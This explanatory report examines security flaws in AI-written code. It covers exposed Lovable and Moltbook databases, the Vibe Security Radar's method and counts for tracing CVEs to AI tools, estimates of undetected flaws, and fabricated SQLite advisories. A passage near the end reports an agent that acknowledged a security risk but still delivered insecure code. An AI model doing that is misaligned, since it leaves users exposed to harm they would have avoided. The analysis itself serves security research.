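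Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that the German security firm Crissy Field scanned many more Lovable projects. Of 34,545 projects that used Supabase, 24,664 (71%) returned some records without a login. Some records, such as a restaurant's menu, should be public, so the 71% includes projects without a flaw. Exposed email addresses are a better sign of a flaw, and 7,403 sites (21%) had them, though some of those may have been business contacts. One company's database contained more than 1,000 passport records.

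### Moltbook's missing database rules

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, had the same problem on a larger scale in early 2026. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site like ordinary visitors and found its Supabase key in the page's code within minutes. The database had no row-level security, so the key gave them access to all of it.

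The exposed Moltbook data included about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Each token would let an attacker post as one of the registered agents. Private messages between agents were also readable, and some contained working credentials for other services, such as keys for OpenAI accounts, so the harm could have spread well beyond Moltbook.

Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026, and the site's maintainer had fixed it by 01:00 the next day. The maintainer needed four rounds of fixes because securing one set of tables left others open. After the first two, the researchers could still edit any post, and they changed one to prove it.

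Wiz reports no misuse by others, but an attacker who had copied the data would have had little reason to announce it. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the flaw independently, so it was evidently not hard to find.

Moltbook's founder had publicly said that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and that AI had built it to his design.

### Applications that were public by default

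In May 2026, the Israeli security firm Red Access announced a scan of applications made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the scan found 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data.

The second figure may be too high. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), which summarises Red Access's own report, says that roughly 5,000 items looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. By that count, about 0.5% of the 380,000 exposed sensitive data. Most of the rest may have been websites meant to be public.

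Red Access sells protection against this kind of exposure, but Axios independently verified several of the applications. One contained internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, and another had details of clinical trials in Britain. Red Access also found summaries of conversations between doctors and patients in an application for a hospital.

This information was visible without altering a query. Some of the tools made new applications public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines had indexed many of these applications. Employees had built and published internal applications, often without their company's knowledge.

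The tool makers objected that a public application isn't necessarily a flaw. Replit's chief executive said users choose whether an application is public and can change the setting with one click. Base44 said the owners of two of the applications had made them public deliberately. Base44 and Lovable also complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses they needed to investigate. Some of the applications went offline after Axios or Red Access drew attention to them, which suggests their owners had not meant to publish them.

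Axios reports no misuse of the exposed data. Red Access did find fake bank and shop sites made with Lovable, but their makers built them to commit fraud.

### Flaws in code and unsafe defaults

One way to tell a flaw in the code from an unsafe default is to ask whether the data would still have been exposed if an expert had written the same application by hand and kept the platform's default settings.

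Even perfect code would not have protected an internal tool that had no login and that its platform published automatically. The model may have written exactly what the employee asked for.

The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a teaching application whose access check was backwards, giving anonymous visitors full access and blocking users who had signed in. The mistake exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. No platform setting caused this, and an ordinary test with a signed-in account should have caught it.

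Missing row-level security can be attributed partly to the AI's code and partly to the platform. The rules are code that the AI could have written when it created the tables, and an expert would have known to add them. But Lovable also allowed people to publish applications without adequate rules, and Palmer blames the platform's defaults. Wiz likewise traces Moltbook's exposure to a single Supabase setting and recommends that AI assistants turn on row-level security automatically.

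The two problems need different remedies. A platform can make every new application private by changing one default, but someone has to find a reversed access check in the application that contains it. Even for row-level security, a default can only block access. The right rule depends on who should see what, and the maker has to specify that.

### How the AI's role became known

In all these cases, outsiders could tell that AI had been involved without analysing the flawed code. Moltbook's founder said so. Lovable exists to have AI write software, and its sites are easy to recognise. Escape, another security company, describes in its *Methodology* how it found more than 4,000 of them by searching for a technical fingerprint. Deng and colleagues relied on markers in the commits.

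Evidence that AI wrote an application's code varies in strength. A commit marker links a specific change to an AI tool, but a platform's name shows only how the project began, since the owner may have edited the code later. Netlify's name is weaker evidence still, because the company has long hosted websites that people wrote by hand.

Most software has none of these clues. If Moltbook's founder had not mentioned AI, Wiz would still have found the open database but would have had little reason to attribute the flaw to AI rather than to the person who set it up.

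## Tracing published vulnerabilities back to AI tools

Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab search the histories of software projects for signs that an AI tool wrote the code behind a published vulnerability, and they post the results on a public dashboard, *Vibe Security Radar*. Hanqing Zhao, the graduate researcher who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that everyone says AI code is insecure, "but nobody is actually tracking it". By 24 March 2026, the researchers had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools.

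### Following one flaw through the radar

One of the listed cases is CVE-2026-22171, a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and control through chat services such as Feishu, a workplace messenger. The description of the flaw and the final verdict below come from Vibe Security Radar's entry, and the steps come from its method page. The code and commit message are simplified illustrations.

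The radar starts by loading advisories in bulk from public databases, including OSV and GitHub's own advisory database. According to the entry for CVE-2026-22171, OpenClaw saved files from Feishu under a name that contained the media key, a code that identifies the file:

```
const file = `${os.tmpdir()}/${mediaKey}`
```

OpenClaw normally writes the file to the computer's temporary folder, `/tmp`. But an attacker who controls the key can set it to `../home/ana/notes.txt`, and OpenClaw then overwrites Ana's notes. The same `..` trick got past the directory check in the Stanford experiment.

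Next, the radar looks for the commit that fixed the flaw. It checks the links in the public databases, and if none of them leads to a commit, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the vulnerability's number. Suppose the fix replaced the key with a random name:

```
- const file = `${os.tmpdir()}/${mediaKey}`
+ const file = `${os.tmpdir()}/${randomUUID()}`
```

The minus sign marks the line the fix removed. The radar takes the version of the file from just before the fix and runs `git blame`, which shows which commit last changed each line. The commit that last changed the removed line presumably introduced the flaw. A fix often changes other files too, so an AI model first picks out the files that matter for security.

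The radar then checks whether the earlier commit carries an AI tool's signature. Its message might look like this:

```
Add media downloads for Feishu

Co-Authored-By: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The last line, known as a co-author trailer, credits Claude. Other signatures include the email address of a tool's own account and set phrases in the message. The method page lists 40 tools whose signatures the radar detects. The radar ignores ordinary automation, such as bots that update libraries.

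Some projects squash each pull request into a single commit, which may lose the trailers. According to Starlog's article *Vibe Security Radar*, the radar avoids this problem by fetching the original commits from GitHub.

Finally, an AI model works out from the fix what went wrong, then examines the signed commit to judge whether the flaw began there. For CVE-2026-22171, the dashboard lists Claude Code as the tool and "GPT-5.4 High" as the verifier.

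A signature applies to a whole commit. It shows that Claude Code took part, but the developer may have typed the dangerous line.

### How the tracing can go wrong

`git blame` finds the last commit that changed a line, which may not be the commit that introduced the vulnerability. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a code base written entirely by AI, notes that this kind of tracing can wrongly blame a commit that only reformatted the code or one that mixed several unrelated changes.

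If a person wrote the media key line and Claude Code later reindented it, the command would point to Claude Code's commit, and the AI judge would have to detect that the line was already dangerous. If Claude Code wrote the line and a person later reindented it, the command would point to the person's commit. The radar would find no signature there, so the case would never reach the judge. The judge can therefore remove false cases but can't restore missed ones.

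Missing checks are also hard to trace. If a function doesn't check the user's permission when it should, the fix may only add lines, which leaves no removed line to trace. The method page gives no rule for such fixes. This matters because Deng and colleagues found that broken access control was the most common problem in AI-built applications.

People's names can also cause false matches. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) searched for AI signatures in the commits that GitHub advisories cite. Its rules initially matched 498 advisories, but in 29 the only evidence was a commit trailer naming one of two people called Devin, which is also the name of a coding agent. Segal and colleagues caught the mistake by checking the matches by hand. The radar also tracks the Devin agent, and could make the same mistake if it matched the name without checking the account.

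The AI judge may also be wrong, and the researchers have changed it over time. The method page describes a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and warns that it may misjudge borderline cases. Later cases on the dashboard list GPT-5.4 instead. According to a Vibe Security Radar project file, a single AI investigator that can read the code and its history replaced an earlier vote among three models. The file also describes audits of individual cases and tests against known answers.

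Starlog reports a precision of about 80% for an initial AI screening, meaning about four in five of the cases it passes on are correct. If the later investigation removed none of the false cases, about 16 of the 78 published cases would be wrong. The true number is probably lower because the investigation is meant to remove false cases, but none of these descriptions gives an error rate for the final verdicts. Starlog also notes that the verdict on a case can change from one run to the next.

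The judge receives only commits with an AI signature, so it might attribute vulnerabilities to them too readily. The researchers could test this by removing the signatures, mixing in human commits and checking how often the judge attributes vulnerabilities to each kind.

### The published counts

By 20 March 2026 the radar had found 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Figures from Infosecurity Magazine and Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* give the following breakdown:

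| Period | New cases |
|---|---|
| 2025, from May | about 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
| 1 to 20 March 2026 | 35 |

Georgia Tech rated 14 of the 74 cases critical and 25 high, or 53% in total. That is about what one would expect for published vulnerabilities in general. Segal and colleagues compared their AI-signed advisories with others from the same months, mostly in 2026, and 50% of the others were critical or high. Georgia Tech's 74 cases are too few to show whether AI-linked flaws are slightly more or less severe than the rest.

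The cases differ widely in the access an attacker needs. In MyTube, an attacker who had not signed in could register a passkey (a replacement for a password) and become an administrator. In Anchorr, an ordinary Discord user could plant code in a page and steal all the application's secrets. To exploit a medium-severity flaw in the encryption library wolfCrypt, an attacker needs physical access to the chip, because they have to disturb it while it is calculating.

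The dashboard reached 78 cases on 24 March, 43 of them of critical or high severity. It still showed that total and date in June, and Panorama, an Italian magazine, repeated both in early September. Georgia Tech does not appear to have published a later count.

### Most advisories have no fix to trace

The 78 cases are about 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories that the radar had scanned by 24 March. But the radar needs a fixing commit to trace a vulnerability, and only 24% of those advisories had one. Some of the rest concern closed-source products, whose history is private, and others don't link to the fix. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,240 advisories that the radar could trace.

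Zhao told The Register that the count is a lower bound and doesn't mean people wrote all the other flaws. He pointed out that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, he argued, its code would be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code. He doesn't find that credible and attributes the low number to blind spots in detection.

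Zhao is right that the count doesn't show AI code is safe, but his comparison exaggerates the gap. Among traceable advisories, the gap is between 0.7% and 4%, a factor of about six.

The age of the flaws could explain all of that gap. A vulnerability published in 2026 may have been in the code for years, like the one in Cloak, and coding agents have only recently become common. Suppose a quarter of the flaws in these advisories came from the past year's commits, and 4% of those commits carried an AI signature. If signed commits were exactly as flawed as the others, their share of the published flaws would be

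0.25 × 4% = 1%.

That is close to the 0.7% the radar found, even though the calculation includes no hidden AI code. The quarter is an assumption, and the 4% dates from early 2026 and would have been lower a year earlier. Still, the low count alone doesn't show that detection misses most cases.

### Why Claude Code leads

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases from March (77%). GitHub Copilot had four, Devin two, and Cursor and Aether one each. Zhao says Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature", whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. When a developer accepts an inline suggestion or pastes code from a chat window, the resulting commit looks entirely human.

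AI coding tools do not always leave a signature, because users can change the setting. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its trailer off. In Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three releases in a row.

To judge whether Claude Code writes more flaws than other tools, we need to know how many signed commits each tool makes. Horikawa and colleagues counted signed commits in 1,226 established GitHub projects from June 2025 to August 2026. Claude Code made 141,034 of the 169,761 commits they attributed to five agents, or 83%. The comparison is rough, since they covered different projects and a longer period, and left out OpenAI's Codex. But it doesn't suggest that Claude Code's share of the flaws is larger than its share of the signed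 commits.

Claude is also the most frequently credited tool when the commits are mostly fixes. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories that cited a commit crediting an AI tool, and Claude appeared in 306 of them (68%). Advisories usually cite the commit that fixed the flaw, so this lead doesn't show that Claude wrote worse code. A tool that signs many commits will probably rank first in any count based on signatures.

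When a change has no signature, even people who examine it closely may disagree about whether AI wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. None of the commits had a signature, so the radar would have classified them as human-written.

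Zhao's team plans to recognise AI code by its style, which will be difficult for the same reasons that classifiers were unreliable in the audits of public repositories. In the tests by Horikawa and colleagues, only 33% of the commits that the best detector flagged came from an agent, and the detector relied mostly on long commit messages and large changes. A person could use such a detector to choose commits to check, but not to establish that an AI wrote a particular flaw.

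### The estimate of 400 to 700 cases

Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times what the radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories in March. He says that the project relies heavily on vibe coding but that its authors removed most of the AI traces, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases.

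If AI caused all 300 flaws, the radar found one in 15 of them, which implies a multiplier of 15. Zhao uses a multiplier of five to ten, so he has evidently made some allowance for flaws with other causes, but neither Infosecurity Magazine nor The Register explains how he chose that range.

The total depends heavily on what we assume about OpenClaw and about everyone else:

| Assumption | Total cases | Multiple of 74 |
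|---|---|---|
| AI caused half of OpenClaw's 300 flaws, and the radar missed nothing elsewhere | 74 + 130 = 204 | 2.8 |
| AI caused all of OpenClaw's 300 flaws, and the radar missed nothing elsewhere | 74 + 280 = 354 | 4.8 |
| The radar missed as large a share everywhere as in the case above | 74 × 15 = 1,110 | 15 |

In the second row, OpenClaw's hidden cases alone bring the multiplier to almost five. So even if Zhao is entirely right about OpenClaw, we can infer almost nothing about other software from a multiplier of five.

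OpenClaw is also an unusual project. By 23 September 2026, GitHub had reviewed 629 advisories for it, more than for any other project that Segal and colleagues examined. The machine-learning library TensorFlow came second with 421, and most projects had just one. A project with hundreds of advisories has probably attracted many people looking for flaws. OpenClaw's developers may also have unusual habits with AI tools and signatures.

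Zhao's claim that the authors removed the traces in OpenClaw may be correct, but neither article gives evidence for it. The traces may also be missing for other reasons. Squashing commits can unintentionally remove a trailer, some advisories may lack a usable fix, and people may have written some of the flawed code.

Missing fixes could produce a similar multiplier even if no signatures were removed. If signed AI code caused the same share of flaws in the advisories without a traceable fix, the total would be 78/0.24 = 325, about four times the published count. Nobody can check that assumption directly for closed-source products, where AI use may be more or less common. It is unclear whether Zhao's estimate includes flaws without a traceable fix.

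A sounder estimate would start with a random sample of recent flaws from many projects. Researchers could ask the developers which tools they used, then count how many of the AI-written flaws carried a signature. If one in four did, the multiplier for missing signatures would be four. Some developers wouldn't remember or wouldn't answer, but the result would at least cover more than one project.

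### Why the count rose in early 2026

The radar's monthly count rose from 6 in January to 35 in March, and the March figure covers only 20 days. At the same pace, the full month would have had about 54 cases.

A rise like this doesn't have to mean that AI tools started writing worse code. The number of cases the radar finds is roughly the product of four things:

cases = AI-written code × flaws per line × share signed × share published with a traceable fix

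If flaws per line stayed constant and each of the other three factors rose by 80%, the count would grow about 5.8-fold (1.8³), which matches the increase from 6 to 35.

The amount of AI-written code grew. The Register cites an analytics site that counted 30.7 billion lines added to public repositories with Claude Code in 90 days. Zhao thinks people also use the tools differently now, building whole projects and "shipping code they've barely read". If so, more flaws would reach published software even if the models made mistakes no more often than before.

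Signed AI commits also became more common in security work. Segal and colleagues found evidence of AI use in commits cited by at most 1.1% of each month's advisories until November 2025. After a brief peak in December, the share was between 1.8% and 3.7% in the first half of 2026, then between 6.4% and 9.9% from July to September. These commits are mostly fixes, so the increase reflects wider use of AI tools, more frequent signing or both, and doesn't show that AI-written code became more dangerous.

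The last factor, the share of flaws that someone finds and publishes, may have changed most in OpenClaw. Five of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard are in that project. If all of its roughly 20 confirmed cases became public in March, all other projects combined would account for about 15 that month, no more than the February total. The total number of CVEs also rose in 2026, which would raise the dashboard's count even if AI's share stayed the same.

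To tell whether AI-written code is getting worse, researchers would have to group flaws by when the code was written. They could take all the signed commits from January 2026, count how many led to a published flaw within a year, and do the same for each later month. They would also need to compare these with unsigned commits from the same projects, because both rates would rise if many people searched for flaws in a given month.

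## What hidden flaws imply for incident counts

The 78 cases on Vibe Security Radar are AI-written flaws that someone found, published and traced to an AI tool. A flaw that misses any of these steps is not counted, so the total depends on how people search for and record flaws as well as on how many exist.

### The recorded count as a product

For flaws that AI tools wrote and people then put into use,

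recorded flaws = flaws shipped × share found × share of those published × share of those attributed to AI.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose AI-written software in use contains 10,000 flaws. People have found 10% of them, published 30% of the ones they found, and traced 20% of the published ones to an AI tool:

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 60.

This record is missing 9,940 flaws. Nobody has found 9,000 of them, people found another 700 but never published them, and the last 240 are public but look like human mistakes.

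Now suppose twice as much auditing raises the share of flaws found from 10% to 20%. The count doubles from 60 to 120, although the code hasn't changed. In practice the increase might be smaller. If the new auditors search the same software and their findings overlap with the earlier ones only by chance, the share found is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and the count is 114. If everyone looks for the same easy flaws, the count will hardly rise.

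The same count can also come from much safer code. If only 1,000 flaws had shipped, but people found 40%, published half of those and attributed 30% of the published ones, the record would again contain 60.

Each share must apply to the flaws that remain after the previous step, so combining figures from different studies is risky. Suppose half of the 1,000 flaws that people found in the first example are in public projects, where developers publish 50% and researchers can attribute 40% of those. The other half are in private code, where companies publish 10% and nobody can attribute any. The average chances are still 30% and 20%, but the record contains 500 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 100 flaws instead of 60, because most published flaws come from public projects, where researchers can attribute some of them.

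Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times the radar's count. That estimate comes from published advisories, so it doesn't cover flaws that nobody has found.

### Flaws that nobody has had time to find

Much AI-written code is new, and people need time to find flaws. A simple model shows how much this matters.

Let *T* be the number of flaws that AI tools have written so far and *F* the number that people have found. If people find hidden flaws at a constant rate *r*, they find *r*(*T* − *F*) a year. Suppose the rate at which tools write new flaws grows by *g* a year. Once this has gone on for a while, *T* and *F* both grow at the same rate, so people must also be finding *gF* a year. Therefore

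*gF* = *r*(*T* − *F*), which gives *F*/*T* = *r*/(*r* + *g*).

If people find half of all flaws within four years, *r* is (ln 2)/4, or 0.17. If the output of flaws doubles every six months, *g* is (ln 2)/0.5, or 1.39. The share found so far is then 0.17/(0.17 + 1.39), or about 11%, so eight out of nine flaws are still hidden, even though people would eventually find them all.

Measurements of flaw lifetimes suggest a slightly higher share. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues studied 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel and Firefox. They linked 5,914 CVEs to the commits that fixed them and estimated when each flaw had entered the code. The average lifetime was 1,501 days (about four years), and the median was 1,078 days (just under three years). The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution,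 which is what a constant *r* produces.

In that distribution, *r* is one divided by the average lifetime, or 0.24 a year. With output doubling every six months, the share found is about 15%. The doubling time is an assumption, so the table includes slower growth, as well as the projects with the shortest average lifetime (Chromium) and one of the longest (OpenSSL):

| Average lifetime of a flaw | Output doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
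|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 years (Chromium) | 26% | 41% | 58% |
| 4.1 years (all 11 projects) | 15% | 26% | 41% |
| 7.1 years (OpenSSL) | 9% | 17% | 29% |

The figures in the OpenSSL row are rougher than those in the other rows. Half of the OpenSSL flaws lasted more than 2,509 days, but a constant rate would give a median of about 1,800 days.

These lifetimes probably make the shares too high for AI-written code in general. Alexopoulos and colleagues could measure only flaws that someone eventually found, and they chose projects with at least 100 CVEs, where many people examine the code. Attackers may be the only people looking for flaws in a small firm's AI-built website. In a test on 1,171 flaws with known origins, their method for estimating lifetimes also overstated the average by 117 days, and its errors for individual flaws were often far larger.

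GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), an older analysis of a broader set of languages, also found long delays, with open-source vulnerabilities often going undetected for more than four years before disclosure. Once a flaw is identified, a fix typically takes just over four weeks, so most of the delay comes before discovery.

When AI-written code is growing rapidly, most of it is new, so most of the flaws found so far must also be new. In the model, the average age of a flaw at discovery is 1/(*r* + *g*). With *r* at 0.24 and *g* at 1.39, that is about seven months, even though the average flaw will last four years. Someone who looked only at the AI-written flaws found so far could wrongly conclude that developers catch them quickly.

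### Why flaws are missing from the record

Many known flaws never get a CVE number. For example, when Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote their paper, Linux developers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs found by syzkaller, an automatic testing tool. Most had no CVE, some because developers fixed them before the next release and others because nobody had established whether they affected security.

Companies that run software on their own servers have even less reason to publish. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that major cloud providers routinely fix flaws found by AI without requesting CVE numbers, which typically go to flaws in software that customers install or that comes from another company. The owner of a single website is in a similar position, so if the owners of the vibe-coded applications that Deng and colleagues audited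 fixed every flaw, the CVE list might not change.

One CVE number can also cover many mistakes. CVE-2019-10207 covers missing checks in Linux Bluetooth drivers for several manufacturers. Developers introduced these flaws in five commits over eight years. If an AI tool had written one of those commits and people the other four, a count of CVEs would have to attribute the whole case to either AI or people. Palmer's script found inadequately protected data in 170 Lovable projects, but he obtained one CVE number for the problem.

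Incident counts also miss flaws that researchers cannot attribute to AI. CVE records have no standard tag for AI authorship, so researchers can trace a flaw's origin only if they know which commit fixed it. Alexopoulos and colleagues searched commit messages, bug trackers and other researchers' lists but found a fixing commit for only 49% of the 11,959 CVEs in their 11 projects. The figure for the Linux kernel was 34%. These projects are well documented and have public histories, whereas outside researchers cannot trace flaws in private code at all.

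### Google's disclosure figures

The record can also grow because people search harder. On 30 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published figures on new CVEs in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

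This doesn't mean that developers wrote twice as many flaws in August as in January. If flaws typically last for years, many of those disclosed in August were already in the code before coding agents became common. In the model, doubling *r* immediately doubles the number of flaws people find each month, and AI tools that search for bugs could have this effect. A few companies clearing a backlog could also raise the total for several months. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story about the findings, reports that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink.

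Very few of these flaws lead to known attacks. The Google researchers saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The true share is higher if some attacks went unnoticed, and it may rise as the newest flaws get older.

If the radar's 78 cases had the same chance of observed exploitation as other CVEs, the expected number of attacks would be 78/431, or about 0.2, with an 83% chance of seeing none. So a lack of known attacks on AI-written flaws would be unsurprising even if those flaws were as dangerous as others.

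### Invented vulnerabilities

In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 security advisories, many of them for SQLite, a database built into a vast number of programs. Researchers at the software company JFrog checked them, and *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that 54 were completely fabricated. The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified.

One of the invented flaws, CVE-2026-51302, was supposedly a use-after-free error in version 3.41.0 of SQLite. The advisory placed the error in a function called `exprComputeOperands`, which SQLite's developers added only in 2025, long after releasing that version. Another advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that was only 2,706 lines long. The JFrog researchers also compiled the official versions of SQLite and used a tool that detects memory errors while running the example attacks from the SQLite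 advisories they analysed, but none of them worked.

The invented flaws nevertheless received high severity scores. The National Vulnerability Database rated CVE-2026-51302 at 9.8 out of 10, and the software company Red Hat initially gave it a 10. Berger explains that anyone can submit a report through MITRE's public form, and that no later step requires anyone to reproduce the flaw. Staff at the National Vulnerability Database used to check reports more thoroughly, but a surge in submissions overwhelmed them in early 2024.

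SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), complained in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE seemed to accept CVEs from anybody without validation but demanded validation before taking one down. In this case the correction was quick. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, told a security mailing list about the problem on 31 July, within days of publication, and SC Media reports that MITRE rejected the whole batch. If the batch included the advisory with the real bug, the rejection also removed a genuine flaw from the record.

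SQLite has an active maintainer and gets attention from security companies. An invented flaw in an obscure library could stay on the list much longer.

The evidence that the flaws don't exist is very strong, but the evidence that an AI invented them is weaker. It relies partly on GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text, and such detectors make mistakes. Still, a person would have been unlikely to cite so much nonexistent code by accident.

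This batch is too small to explain the rise in disclosures. Even if all 54 had counted towards July's total of 10,477 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), they would have made up about 0.5% of it. They also wouldn't add to the number of flaws attributed to AI tools, because an invented flaw has no real fix and so no commit to trace. They would therefore make AI's share of all CVEs look slightly smaller.

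### Blaming AI for mixed work

Some real flaws may be counted as AI-written even though a person was responsible for them, because commit signatures and `git blame` can both point to the wrong author.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested an earlier method that used `git blame` to find the commit that introduced a flaw. Its creators had checked 96 of its results by hand and reported 96% accuracy. But it was only about 40% accurate when tested on flaws whose origins developers and other researchers had already established.

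The radar adds an AI judge, so its error rate could be much lower. But the gap between 96% and 40% suggests that checking whether a system's verdicts look right is much weaker than testing the system against known answers.

### Four meanings of "AI vulnerability"

A flaw found by an AI wasn't necessarily written by one. For example, an AI research agent called Hacktron AI discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, but that doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the flawed code. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure.

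News reports use similar phrases for several different things:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | A model wrote the flawed code | CVE-2026-22171 in OpenClaw, according to the radar |
| AI-discovered | An AI tool found the flaw | CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's software |
| In AI software | The flawed program runs or manages AI models | CVE-2026-42271 in LiteLLM |
| AI-invented | A model made up the report | Probably CVE-2026-51302, supposedly in SQLite |

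One flaw can have several labels. OpenClaw is itself AI software, so its flaw belongs in at least two rows.

Help Net Security reports that half of the flaws Google's researchers identified as likely AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers attribute this pattern largely to how people use the tools, since research teams point them at critical infrastructure and sensitive parts of programs. A reader who confused "AI-discovered" with "AI-written" might wrongly conclude that AI tools write unusually dangerous flaws.

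Google's count of AI-discovered flaws is also too low, partly because CVE records have no standard tag for these flaws either. A tag for who discovered a flaw would fix that problem but would not help identify who wrote the flawed code.

### Whether an unexploited flaw is an incident

CVE lists record flaws, whether or not anyone has suffered from them. AI incident databases usually start from harm.

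The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. It classifies an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected" separately, as an issue. A flaw that a researcher has reported but nobody has exploited would normally be an issue.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction in *Name it to tame it*, where incidents involve harm and hazards are situations that could lead to it.

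*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a wider working definition of an incident, which includes both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. According to the paper, no consensus on a definition had emerged by July 2025.

Applied to security flaws, the definitions give roughly these results:

| Situation | AI Incident Database | OECD | Harm or near miss |
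|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found the flaw | Issue, but nobody can report it | Hazard, but nobody can report it | Unclear, since nothing has happened yet |
| A researcher reports it before any attack | Usually an issue | Hazard | Arguably a near miss |
| An attacker uses it to steal data | Incident, if someone links it to AI | Incident, if someone links it to AI | Harm event, if someone links it to AI |

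The middle row is the hardest to classify. Wiz's researchers could read private messages on Moltbook but reported the flaw, so one editor might call the incident a near miss and another an actual breach of privacy. The engineer's access to Lovable sites is closer to the third row.

Editors of incident databases often have to decide cases without knowing exactly what happened. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found recurring ambiguities that make incidents hard to index. Because some uncertainty about causes and harms is unavoidable, the database records allegations and doesn't independently rule on every factual claim. A flaw's listing in the database is weaker evidence that AI wrote the code than a signed commit is.

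A database limited to actual harm would contain almost none of the flaws that AI tools write. In the invented example, 60 flaws reached the public record with AI named as the author. If attackers visibly exploited 0.23% of them, the expected number of incidents would be 0.14, so the original 10,000 flaws would probably produce no entry.

### Whether unintended flaws are misbehaviour

People also disagree about what belongs in a record of AI misbehaviour. "Misbehaviour" suggests that a system acted against its instructions or its user's interests, such as by deceiving the user or deleting files without permission. A missing check on a user's input is usually just a mistake.

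One argument for counting unintended flaws is that a data theft harms its victim just as much when nobody intended the flaw behind it. Incident reports also serve purposes for which intent matters little. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several, including preventing repeated harms, testing safeguards and estimating risks for insurance. An insurer, for example, needs to know how often AI-written code leads to a claim, regardless of intent.

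It can also be hard to tell from the code whether a flaw was intentional. GitHub notes that a good backdoor, a flaw that someone plants on purpose, can look exactly like an ordinary programming mistake. A record that excluded every apparent mistake might therefore exclude some sabotage.

Some unplanned flaws are also less excusable than others. Models recognise some flaws in their own code when asked to review it. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the agent sometimes acknowledged a risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. A user who would have wanted to avoid that risk could reasonably call this misbehaviour, especially if the warning was easy to miss.

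The main argument against including these flaws in incident counts is that people make the same mistakes. If a developer forgets to check a server's name, we call it a bug. Calling the same mistake misbehaviour when a model makes it would imply a difference in kind without evidence of one. Responsibility is also often shared, because a developer accepted the code or a platform chose an unsafe default.

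Flaws could also far outnumber everything else in the record. Deng and colleagues found 1,186 confirmed flaws in a single audit, more than the roughly 750 incidents that Paeth and colleagues reviewed. If each flaw counted as one case of misbehaviour, the total would mostly measure how much code AI tools write and how many people audit it. A rise in rarer and possibly more worrying behaviour, such as deception, would be hard to see.

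A database can meet both concerns by recording in one field whether anyone was harmed, and in another whether the model made an unacknowledged mistake, warned the user, or acted against an instruction. Insurers could then use every entry that involved harm, and researchers interested in deception could leave out the ordinary bugs. It would still be a mistake to add all the entries into one total.

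### What a low count can and can't show

A low count of AI-written flaws is weak evidence that AI-written code is safe, because the count would likely be low whether or not the code was safe. Each recorded case shows that a tool can contribute to a particular kind of flaw, provided the flaw was correctly traced to the tool. But a lack of cases is informative only if people searched thoroughly and would have recognised an AI-written flaw when they saw one.

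Flaws in human code can also stay hidden for years, and developers quietly fix many of those too, so hidden flaws don't show that AI-written code is worse than human code. But two of the losses affect AI-written code more.

Incident counts can understate AI's share of security flaws because a flaw without an AI signature counts as human-written by default. Suppose a record contains 1,000 published flaws. AI tools wrote 100 of them, but researchers can trace only 20 to AI. The recorded AI share is then 2%, when the true share is 10%.

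Whether even the corrected 10% is high or low depends on how much of the code AI wrote:

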